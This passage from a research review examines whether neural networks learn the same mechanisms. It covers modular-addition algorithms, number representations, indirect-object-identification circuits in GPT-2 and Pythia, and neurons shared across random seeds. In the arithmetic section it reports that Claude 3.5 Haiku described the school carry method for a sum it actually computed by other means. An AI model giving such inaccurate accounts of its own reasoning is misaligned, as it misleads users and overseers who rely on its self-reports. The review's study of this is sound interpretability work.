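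The evidence for the coset account was good. For more than 99% of neurons, knowing the coset reduced the variation in the neuron's input, usually to almost nothing. When the team replaced the networks' nonlinear function, which sets negative values to zero, with the absolute value, loss fell, as the coset account suggests and the matrix account does not. The team could also explain the earlier evidence, because counting the cosets that two shuffles share gives scores that correlate with the traces.

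Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both explanations describe individual neurons correctly but are incomplete. They found that each representation's matrices rearrange a small set of vectors that the network has learned. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors. Neurons built from these sets show both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern.

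Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. They ran the programs on 100 new networks trained on S5. The program based on the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of them. The program based on the combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and gave no guarantee for about half. Many of the networks where it failed visibly departed from the proposed structure, for example by missing neurons. Even on a toy task with one design and one dataset, the best available explanation fully covers only about half of the seeds.

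They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the effects were in the same direction as before. An explanation can therefore pass such tests and still be wrong, which is a reason for caution about language-model circuits supported by similar evidence.

Wu and colleagues' account also explains why networks trained from different seeds learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one, although the two looked equally complex. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. Representations rank in the same order by the size of their smallest vector set as by how often the 50 networks learned them. Which representations a network learns is still random,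 but circuits that need fewer neurons are more likely, and a researcher could predict the odds for a new seed.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks trained on identical data can learn different algorithms. They trained a standard one-layer transformer and one with constant attention weights on addition modulo 59, then compared them. The dispute about shuffles, by contrast, was over how to explain networks of the same design.

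In the standard transformer, they found Nanda and colleagues' method, which they called the Clock. A network with constant attention can't easily multiply the sines and cosines of its two inputs, as the Clock requires. It averages the two points on the circle instead, which gives a midpoint somewhere inside. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network can read the answer from the direction of that line. The regions around these lines look like slices, hence the name Pizza. For one frequency, the two scores are:

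$$\text{Clock: } \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

$$\text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

The extra factor shrinks as the two inputs get further apart on the circle, because their midpoint moves towards the center. For 3 and 6 modulo 7, it is 0.22 at frequency 1 but 0.90 at frequency 2. The second circle therefore contributes most of the correct answer's score, which is still the highest at 1.12, compared with 0.36 for the next-best answer. This makes a Pizza network depend more heavily on having several circles.

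When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With three circles, that network was right 91.4% of the time and the standard network 100%. Zhong and colleagues did not explain how the MLP layer carries out its part of the Pizza method, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they confirmed this step only by running every possible input.

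They then varied the attention gradually between constant and standard. Networks with more attention learned the Clock, while those with less learned the Pizza, and wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. All the networks in this comparison had perfect accuracy, so no one could have told from their answers which algorithm they had learned.

Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy arranged their numbers in clean circles, and 6–12% of deeper ones did. Some networks placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. These results are strong evidence of variety, but they don't isolate the effect of the seed, because the runs also differed in attention and sometimes in width.

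### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock, Pizza and coset accounts all describe versions of one procedure. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only positive number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and the cosets share only one number in that range.

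Networks do something similar but less exact. A neuron with a given frequency responds to a group of answers that lie near one another on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency leaves a different group of candidates, and only the correct answer is in every group. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed to clearly separate the correct answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In experiments on MLPs and transformers with many moduli, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

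This is good evidence for weak universality but not for the strong form, because the choice of frequencies is left to chance and the procedure is deliberately abstract enough to include both the Clock and the Pizza. The details also depend on the architecture. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding of its inputs uses all available frequencies. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces them to a handful, though McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

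Later that year, a partly overlapping team made the bolder claim that Clock and Pizza networks are nearly the same in detail (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They examined all the neurons that share a frequency as a group, rather than one at a time. If each neuron treats $a$ and $b$ alike, the group's inputs must form a flat disc, the shape that Pizza midpoints make. If each neuron treats them independently, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock's circle can't occur under either condition.

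Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc when they analyzed the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which inputs made each neuron respond most. On a standard measure of distance, the distributions of these inputs for the Clock and Pizza designs were 0.02 apart, while each was about 0.1 from the distribution for an MLP that adds its two inputs. Another MLP, which receives the inputs side by side, formed a torus. The researchers count the torus in the same family of shapes as the disc because flattening a torus in the right direction gives the disc.

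This considerably weakens the best-known counterexample to universality but doesn't eliminate it. Zhong and colleagues also found that the final scores depended strongly on the distance between $a$ and $b$ in the Pizza network and much less in the Clock network, and a shared shape in the first layer doesn't by itself explain this difference. Whether a torus and a disc count as the same representation also depends on how abstractly one describes them.

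Work from 2026 examines how training might cause the convergence. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each neuron in a two-layer network gradually settles on a single frequency. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each neuron gives a biased signal about the sum, and the network reaches the right answer by a kind of majority vote among neurons with different frequencies. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a lone neuron on the task need not produce a single frequency, so the pattern is common but not an automatic result of training.

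### How language models represent numbers

Language models learn arithmetic from text, alongside everything else, and have to produce ordinary sums rather than sums modulo 113. Circles still appear in how they represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers on a generalized helix. A helix circles as it moves forward, so a number's position on it can represent both its rough size and its remainder, such as its last digit. Interventions on the helix strongly affected the models' addition and subtraction.

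Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looked for such patterns across many model families. They took the vectors that models assign to the tokens 0 to 999 before any layer has run, and measured how strongly these vectors repeat at each period. Every model had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. These included GPT-2, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, Llama 3 and 4, DeepSeek-V3, several models that are not standard transformers, and GloVe, a much older method of turning words into vectors.

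The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 are weaker evidence of universality than they appear. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number occurs in the training text, and the counts have peaks at the same periods. A model can therefore reproduce the pattern by learning which numbers are common.

They therefore separated the peaks from a more useful property, whether a simple classifier can read a number's remainder from its vector. A made-up representation with a single entry shows how the two come apart:

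$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

The first term depends on the last digit and the second on the remaining digits. If $B$ is tiny, all numbers that end in 7 are close together, and a simple classifier can easily pick them out. If $B$ is large, 17 is between 16 and 18 and far from 27, so the classifier does little better than guessing. The peak at period 10 is equally strong in both cases.

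The difference also appears in real networks. Fu and colleagues trained several model designs on the same 10 billion tokens and scored how well a classifier could recover the last digit, from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). A transformer scored 85, while an LSTM, an older kind of language model, scored about 0 despite having a larger peak at period 10. When they replaced the numbers in each document with numbers from other documents, the transformer's score fell to 29. When they drew every number at random in proportion to its frequency, the score fell to chance, but the peaks remained.

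Published models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters pass this stricter test, with almost perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. The last digit therefore seems to be a feature that models from different developers share. One reason is that they were all trained on text that uses base 10. When Fu and colleagues trained networks to add in base 15, the remainders that the networks represented clearly were those after division by 3, 5 and 15.

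The way a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, with three digits to a token. Each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry, and the networks learned the same periods with every training algorithm the team used. When the numbers were short enough to fit in one token, the results varied with the training algorithm and the seed. Under one algorithm, the network trained from one seed learned to add new pairs, while the network trained from the other never did. The team used only two seeds per condition, but the contrast suggests that open and closed models that split numbers differently could learn to add differently.

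### From representation to mechanism

Models that represent numbers in the same way can still add them differently. The Clock and Pizza algorithms, for example, both start from numbers on circles. Three well-known accounts describe how pretrained models add numbers once they have represented them, and at first sight these accounts seem to conflict.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models use the Clock algorithm, combining the helices for $a$ and $b$ into a helix for $a+b$ and then reading the answer from it.

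In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues report that the open models they studied, including Llama 3, do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. The bag is a collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. One neuron might fire when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a given number. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the correct answer ends up with the highest score.

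The third account comes from Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the sum 36 + 59, they traced two parallel paths. One estimates the answer at around 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which doesn't match the mechanism they traced.

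All three accounts include information about the answer's approximate size and its remainder, but they describe different parts of the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the shape of the representation, Nikankin and colleagues the behavior of single neurons, and Lindsey and colleagues the features active on one prompt. A neuron that reads one circle of a helix would respond to every tenth number, which would look like a last-digit heuristic to someone who examined that neuron alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark used helices to model the inputs of individual neurons. McCracken and colleagues' approximate cosets work similarly, since each neuron supports a group of candidate answers and the network combines the groups.

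But the findings conflict on how models compute the last digit. The Clock adds angles, so the same operation works for every pair of digits. Claude's feature for 6 and 9 looks more like an entry in a memorized addition table, which would need separate entries for other pairs. Damaging one entry should affect only sums with those final digits, whereas damaging the circle for last digits should affect nearly all sums. Researchers could test this by applying all three methods to the same open model, then removing the circle and checking whether the last-digit heuristics stop working.

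The accounts also come from different models, so some of the disagreement could come from differences between the models. The evidence for weak universality is fairly good, because the same two kinds of information appear in open models and in a closed one. The evidence for strong universality is poor. A researcher who had studied addition only in Llama could reasonably have expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to represent last digits, but could not have known whether it would add them by rotation or by lookup.

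## Circuits for one task compared across model families

Copying and addition need only small mechanisms. A larger test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause. One team mapped a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small in 2022, and others have since looked for the same circuit in other models.

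Studies of the same task in different model families don't always agree, either because the models work differently or because different methods find different circuits in the same model.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. On 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. A model can solve the task by listing the names so far, discarding any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. The team found 26 heads that together do roughly this.

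They started at the output and worked backwards with path patching, copying activations from similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. A few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. The team then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on back to the input. They sorted the 26 heads into seven kinds:

| Kind of head | What it does in the example |
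|---|---|
| Previous-token | Records at "went" that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attends to the first and records its position |
| Induction | At the second "John", attends to "went" and also signals that "John" is a repeat |
| S-inhibition | At the final "to", attends to the second "John" and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | At the final "to", attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
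| Negative name mover | Attends to "Mary" in the same way but lowers its score |
| Backup name mover | Takes over the copying if the name movers stop working |

In a repeating sequence, the induction heads would raise the score of "went", but in this circuit later heads use their output to locate the first "John". The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) then pass on both the repeated name and its position. The position had the greater effect on where the name movers attended.

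The evidence for the name movers is good. These heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. When the team simulated each head attending fully to a name, the head's five most promoted tokens included that name in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues did not analyze the MLP layers, although the model fails the task if all of them after the first are removed. They also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, where some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to the two names, which suggested more complex behavior.

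### How researchers score a circuit

A circuit is faithful if it can do the task without the rest of the model. To measure this, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. They then computed the average difference between the two names' logits:

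$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})\big]$$

The full model $M$ had a difference of 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The circuit $C$ came within 0.46 of that:

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} = \frac{3.56 - 0.46}{3.56} \approx 87\%$$

But a high score doesn't show that the circuit includes everything the model uses. When the team removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was also about as faithful as the full one.

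Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether performance stayed similar:

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

The gap was small for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when the team searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so even this unusually careful analysis missed something important.

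### A stable algorithm with changing heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Besides IOI, it covered three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

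Because each model had 154 checkpoints, they needed a faster way to find circuits than patching the connections between components one at a time. They used EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

The heads in these circuits changed during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main "successor" head, which raises the score of the next item in a series, stopped doing this just as a head six layers deeper started. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady.

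Tigges and colleagues tested whether the IOI algorithm had changed too by measuring how much each step depended on the expected kind of head. For example, they measured the effect of removing the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers as a share of the effect of removing all earlier heads' input. These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. None shifted dramatically after the circuit had formed, in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

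This is good evidence for weak universality within one family, though the circuits differed in detail. Pythia-160M's circuit didn't use duplicate-token heads, as the larger models' circuits did, and larger models generally had larger circuits. The tasks were easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues thought that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms. Because all the Pythia models share a design and training data, the experiment couldn't show whether another developer's models would have similar circuits.

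### Differences between families

Copy-suppression heads have opposite effects on performance in GPT-2 small and Pythia. Tigges and colleagues use this term for heads that lower the score of a name the model is already likely to output. In GPT-2 small, these are the negative name movers, which hurt performance by lowering the score of "Mary". In Pythia, they help because both names already have high scores before these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the more repeated name, "John". A researcher who knew only the GPT-2 circuit would recognize these heads in Pythia but predict the wrong effect from removing them.

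*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) compares models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters from different families on another simple task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. Qwen models of different sizes had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads wrote the signal that the answer depended on. In the other families, the relevant information appeared much earlier in the network and was spread over many components.

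This result is discouraging for someone using an open model as a surrogate. Removing a few heads might disable the comparison in one Qwen model and, with some searching, in another. The same approach could fail in a different family because there might be no small set of heads to remove, and the user couldn't detect this from the models' similar answers.

### How much depends on the method

Before attributing such differences to the models, we need to know how much circuits vary when the model stays the same. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured this in five models: two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks included IOI, addition, logic problems and school science questions.

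For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers took the 10% of components with the highest scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of these 1,000 circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with single MLP neurons.

They asked two questions about each circuit. Is it consistent, meaning that the same components recur from example to example? And is it specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit would? For task $A$, the specificity gap is

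$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that the model loses on task $A$ when researchers remove the circuit for task $B$. With EAP-IG, the results were:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
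| Overlap between circuits for different tasks (1 = identical) | 0.56 | near zero for most pairs |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but barely task-specific. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Removing components like these harms almost any task. Circuits made of neurons were task-specific but inconsistent, as were circuits made of SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B.

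This weakens a common argument for shared mechanisms. Two circuits may consist mostly of the same kinds of component because every task needs those components. Addition was a partial exception, since the components found only in its circuit accounted for 95% of the model's accuracy on addition but only 25% on other tasks.

Li and Subramani repeated the search with a second method, relevance patching, which traces importance backwards through the network by different rules. It led to the same broad conclusions but found different circuits. For the same task and model, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. If one team used EAP-IG on Gemma and another used relevance patching on Llama, we would learn almost nothing about the models from a difference between their circuits.

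Even when the same method is used on both model families, it can create an apparent difference between them. The EAP-IG circuits for the two Gemma models consisted of 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks, while in Llama 3.2 3B the share was at most 41%. This gap could arise because MLP blocks make up about 11% of Gemma's components but only 4% of Llama's, which has more heads in each layer. A circuit made of the top 10% of components can therefore be entirely MLP blocks in Gemma but at most about 40% MLP blocks in Llama, even if MLP blocks rank highest in both.

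### Different circuits that do the same thing

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) held the model and the task constant and varied only the words in the input. Their main task was continuing a repeated sequence, which is what induction heads do. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in Pythia's training data, and added a mixed control. They extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

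ACDC, the method used to find the circuits, tests connections one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. The circuits it found for rarer words were larger and contained different connections, so Pythia appeared to have a separate mechanism for copying rare words.

The team then ran each circuit on words from the other bands. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the team extracted a circuit again with new words from the same band, they also got different connections that did the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that a model has many overlapping routes for the same computation, and that small differences in the input determine which ones the method keeps.

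A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so the team trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt under one cue and answering from a memorized list under another. In six of these models, the team confirmed by direct ablation that the rules depended on different components, and its procedure found circuits that differed in both structure and function. This makes the result for Pythia much more convincing, although the team did not test for differences at the level of single features or token positions.

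A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. If a circuit includes one of a head's 50 connections, many researchers keep all 50 during the test, whereas a stricter test keeps only that one. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Under the stricter test, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the accuracy of Pythia models above 160 million parameters, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size recovered 2–15%.

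### Comparing models without describing the algorithm

If a model contains many valid circuits for one task, comparing a single circuit from each of two models is a poor test of whether they learned the same ones. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, argues that explanations meant to apply across seeds and architectures should be based on what all implementations of a function have in common.

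In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva turn a similar idea into a test. They count two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each model by altering parts that the task doesn't use, since such changes should leave the explanation intact. They then compare the variants' internal representations, by measuring how well a linear transformation of one variant's activations reproduces the other's. The test has three steps:

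1. Make two variants of model 1 and two of model 2.
2. Check whether a variant of model 1 is closer to the other variant of model 1 than to a variant of model 2. Score 1 if so and 0 if not. Do the same starting from model 2.
3. Repeat this $n$ times and add up the scores to get a total $s$.

The result, which they call congruity, is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the models work differently, each variant should always be closer to its own sibling, so $s = 2n$ and congruity is 0. If they work the same way, a sibling should be closer only about half the time, so $s = n$ and congruity is 1.

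Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by looking for duplicates. They made 100 transformers from each program, with varied sizes and weights. Congruity was high between transformers made from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between transformers made from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding transformers, so it also reflected partial similarity.

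Sun and Toneva then applied the test to IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Earlier circuit studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one throughout Pythia. The test reproduced this grouping. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva could not explain why two cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, were more alike than expected.

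They conclude that on IOI, interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to understand Pythia-2.8B. This is reasonable for the overall algorithm but too strong for the details, since Tigges and colleagues found duplicate-token heads in the larger Pythia models and not in the 160M one. Models in a family also share training data, which could explain the grouping by making their representations similar whatever algorithm they use. The first experiment doesn't rule this out, although its transformers varied in size and weights. A better check would be to find two models from one family that solve a task differently and see whether congruity falls.

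Outsiders can't run this test on a closed model, but a company could compare its own model with an open one and publish the score without releasing any weights.

### Which differences are real

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked their results by taking a circuit found in one condition and running it in another. This check works only within a single model, because a connection between two specific heads in Pythia has no counterpart in GPT-2. Researchers who compare model families therefore need other ways to rule out an unstable method as the cause of differences between circuits.

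Researchers can measure how much the results of a circuit search vary when they repeat it on the same model. The comparison of Pythia with Mamba did this for features by retraining the SAEs on the same model. A difference between two families' circuits should likewise be larger than the difference between two searches of one model before researchers attribute it to the families.

Another option is to rely on the effects of removing a component rather than on which components a method selects. The evidence on copy-suppression heads holds up fairly well by this standard. Whether they help or hurt doesn't depend on an algorithm's choice among interchangeable connections, and the congruity scores also separate GPT-2 from Pythia. The evidence would be stronger if one team had measured the heads in both families with identical prompts. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated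 ones, while Tigges and colleagues found their circuits by changing which of the two names was repeated. Still, IOI is the best-supported case here of two families solving a task with the same kinds of head but different circuits.

The number-comparison result is harder to judge because a systematic bias in the search, though not random noise, could make the Qwen models agree with one another and differ from the rest. Models in one family have similar proportions of heads and MLP blocks, and those proportions were enough to make Gemma's circuits look different from Llama's. This objection applies less to the finding that information appears earlier in the other families than to the finding that it is spread over more components, since the number of heads in a layer has no obvious effect on how early a signal appears.

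## Neurons in models that differ only in their random seed

When GPT-2 and Pythia solve a task with different circuits, the cause could be their architecture, their training data or chance. Researchers can isolate chance by training the same architecture on the same data several times and changing only the random seed. This is the most favorable test of universality, because models from two developers are unlikely to resemble each other more than models that differ only in their seed do.

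Few teams can afford to train a language model repeatedly for no gain in performance, so most of this work relies on a few public releases. In 2021, researchers at Stanford released five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues added nine runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten seeds per size, with 154 snapshots of each run. Trott tracked previous-token heads in runs of this kind. The Pythia seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the training data, so either could cause a difference between two runs.

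### How far seeds agree in their predictions

Pythia models of the same size usually reach similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they often choose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, that would mean choosing the same answer 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers whose loss spiked during training and whose final accuracy was unusually low.

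Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that Pythia models assign to every possible next token. For two seeds with distributions $p$ and $q$, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $s$ in the vocabulary, and the result is zero when the two distributions are identical. If one seed gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and the other gives each name 50%, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text. Agreement went through four phases:

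| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Barely changes | Giving every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Learning how common each token is, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Starting to use context, each in its own way |
| 2,000 to 143,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | Settling on their final predictions |

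Loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the models all got better at predicting text while becoming less similar to one another. The last phase started at about the time induction heads formed. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may help stabilize training, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest models barely reconverged, and ended training about as far apart as they had started. Seeds agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they ended further apart than before training. The experiment's five seeds included seed 3, one of the 410M outliers, so the result for the largest size may understate how well normal runs agree.

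If two models trained from different seeds predict different words after the same text, something inside them must differ, so a complete match of features and circuits is impossible at these sizes. But models can also differ inside when their outputs match. The Clock and Pizza networks gave identical answers by what seemed to be different algorithms, so researchers have to compare models' components to find out whether they work the same way.

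### Matching neurons one to one

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared single neurons across the five Stanford seeds at each model size. They ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and recorded every neuron's activations. For each neuron $i$ in the first model, they found the neuron $j$ in each other model $m$ whose activations correlated most closely with those of $i$.

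With tens of thousands of candidates, even a neuron with no real counterpart will have a best match. The team therefore repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, roughly a random rotation of the layer. If single neurons had no special significance, these mixtures would match just as well. A neuron's excess correlation is its average advantage over this baseline:

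$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j} - \max_{j}\bar\rho_{i,j}\Big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of four other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixture. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. About 1.3% of neurons qualified in both GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and Pythia-160M, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

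Gurnee and colleagues thought universal neurons might become rarer as models grow, but that wouldn't explain the low share in Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small.

The exact percentages mean little, because the threshold is arbitrary. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-2 small with 5 million tokens. Three-quarters of the way through training, the share of universal neurons was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. Most neurons lacked a close counterpart at all three thresholds. Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next snapshot.

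Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others hardly changed them. If this is right, GPT-2 small works almost normally without about 94% of its neurons, which is hard to believe. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

The neurons that did recur were mostly easy to interpret. They were usually inactive but occasionally fired strongly, as one would expect of a detector for something specific. Many responded to one particular word or word fragment. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron fired most strongly on the letter alone and less strongly on tokens starting with it. Others responded to a comma in the previous position, to medical text, or to places in Canada.

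Gurnee and colleagues also examined how neurons affect the rest of the model. Some raise the scores of a group of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower them. A few affect the model's confidence instead. One such neuron in GPT-2 medium adds a large vector to the residual stream, and this vector favors no particular token. The model rescales the stream to a standard size before computing its final scores, so adding the vector shrinks everything else in the stream. This moves the scores closer together and makes the model less certain, without changing its ranking of the tokens much.

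In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote groups of tokens became more common from about halfway through the layers, until neurons that suppress tokens outnumbered them at the very end. Single runs of five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, had largely the same pattern. This is better evidence for universality than one would expect from the 1.3% figure. It fits weak universality well, because the seeds have similar kinds of neurons in similar layers even though most individual neurons have no close counterpart.

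### Whether a neuron is the right unit

Gurnee and colleagues took the small share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does. The usual reason is polysemanticity, which means that one neuron represents several concepts. If neurons are polysemantic, two models trained from different seeds could represent the same concepts but distribute them differently among their neurons.

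This would greatly lower the correlations. Suppose a neuron responds equally to places in Canada and to opening parentheses, while a neuron in a model trained from another seed responds equally to places in Canada and to years. If the three concepts occur independently and contribute equally to the variation in activations, the two neurons have a correlation of 0.5. Subtracting the baseline puts the pair below the threshold. If each neuron responds to three concepts and they share one, the correlation is 0.33. A test of single neurons could therefore show almost nothing in common between two models with identical features. Gurnee and colleagues suggested repeating their experiment with SAE latents, and other researchers have since compared latents across seeds.

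*Contrastive Projection* (2026) also suggests that models trained from different seeds can share a distinction without sharing the details of how they represent it. The method takes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as nationality, converts the model's internal state on each into token scores, and subtracts one set from the other. The tokens with the largest differences indicate what the model has distinguished. Across five seeds of Pythia-410M, the top ten tokens barely overlapped, with about 45 different tokens filling the 50 places. For nationality, the top tokens in every seed were names from French-speaking regions, but the names differed. A score for the intended distinction was positive for all four contrasts in all five seeds. However, four contrasts are few, and on two of them the top tokens were mostly fragments that differed from seed to seed.

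### The return to neurons in 2026

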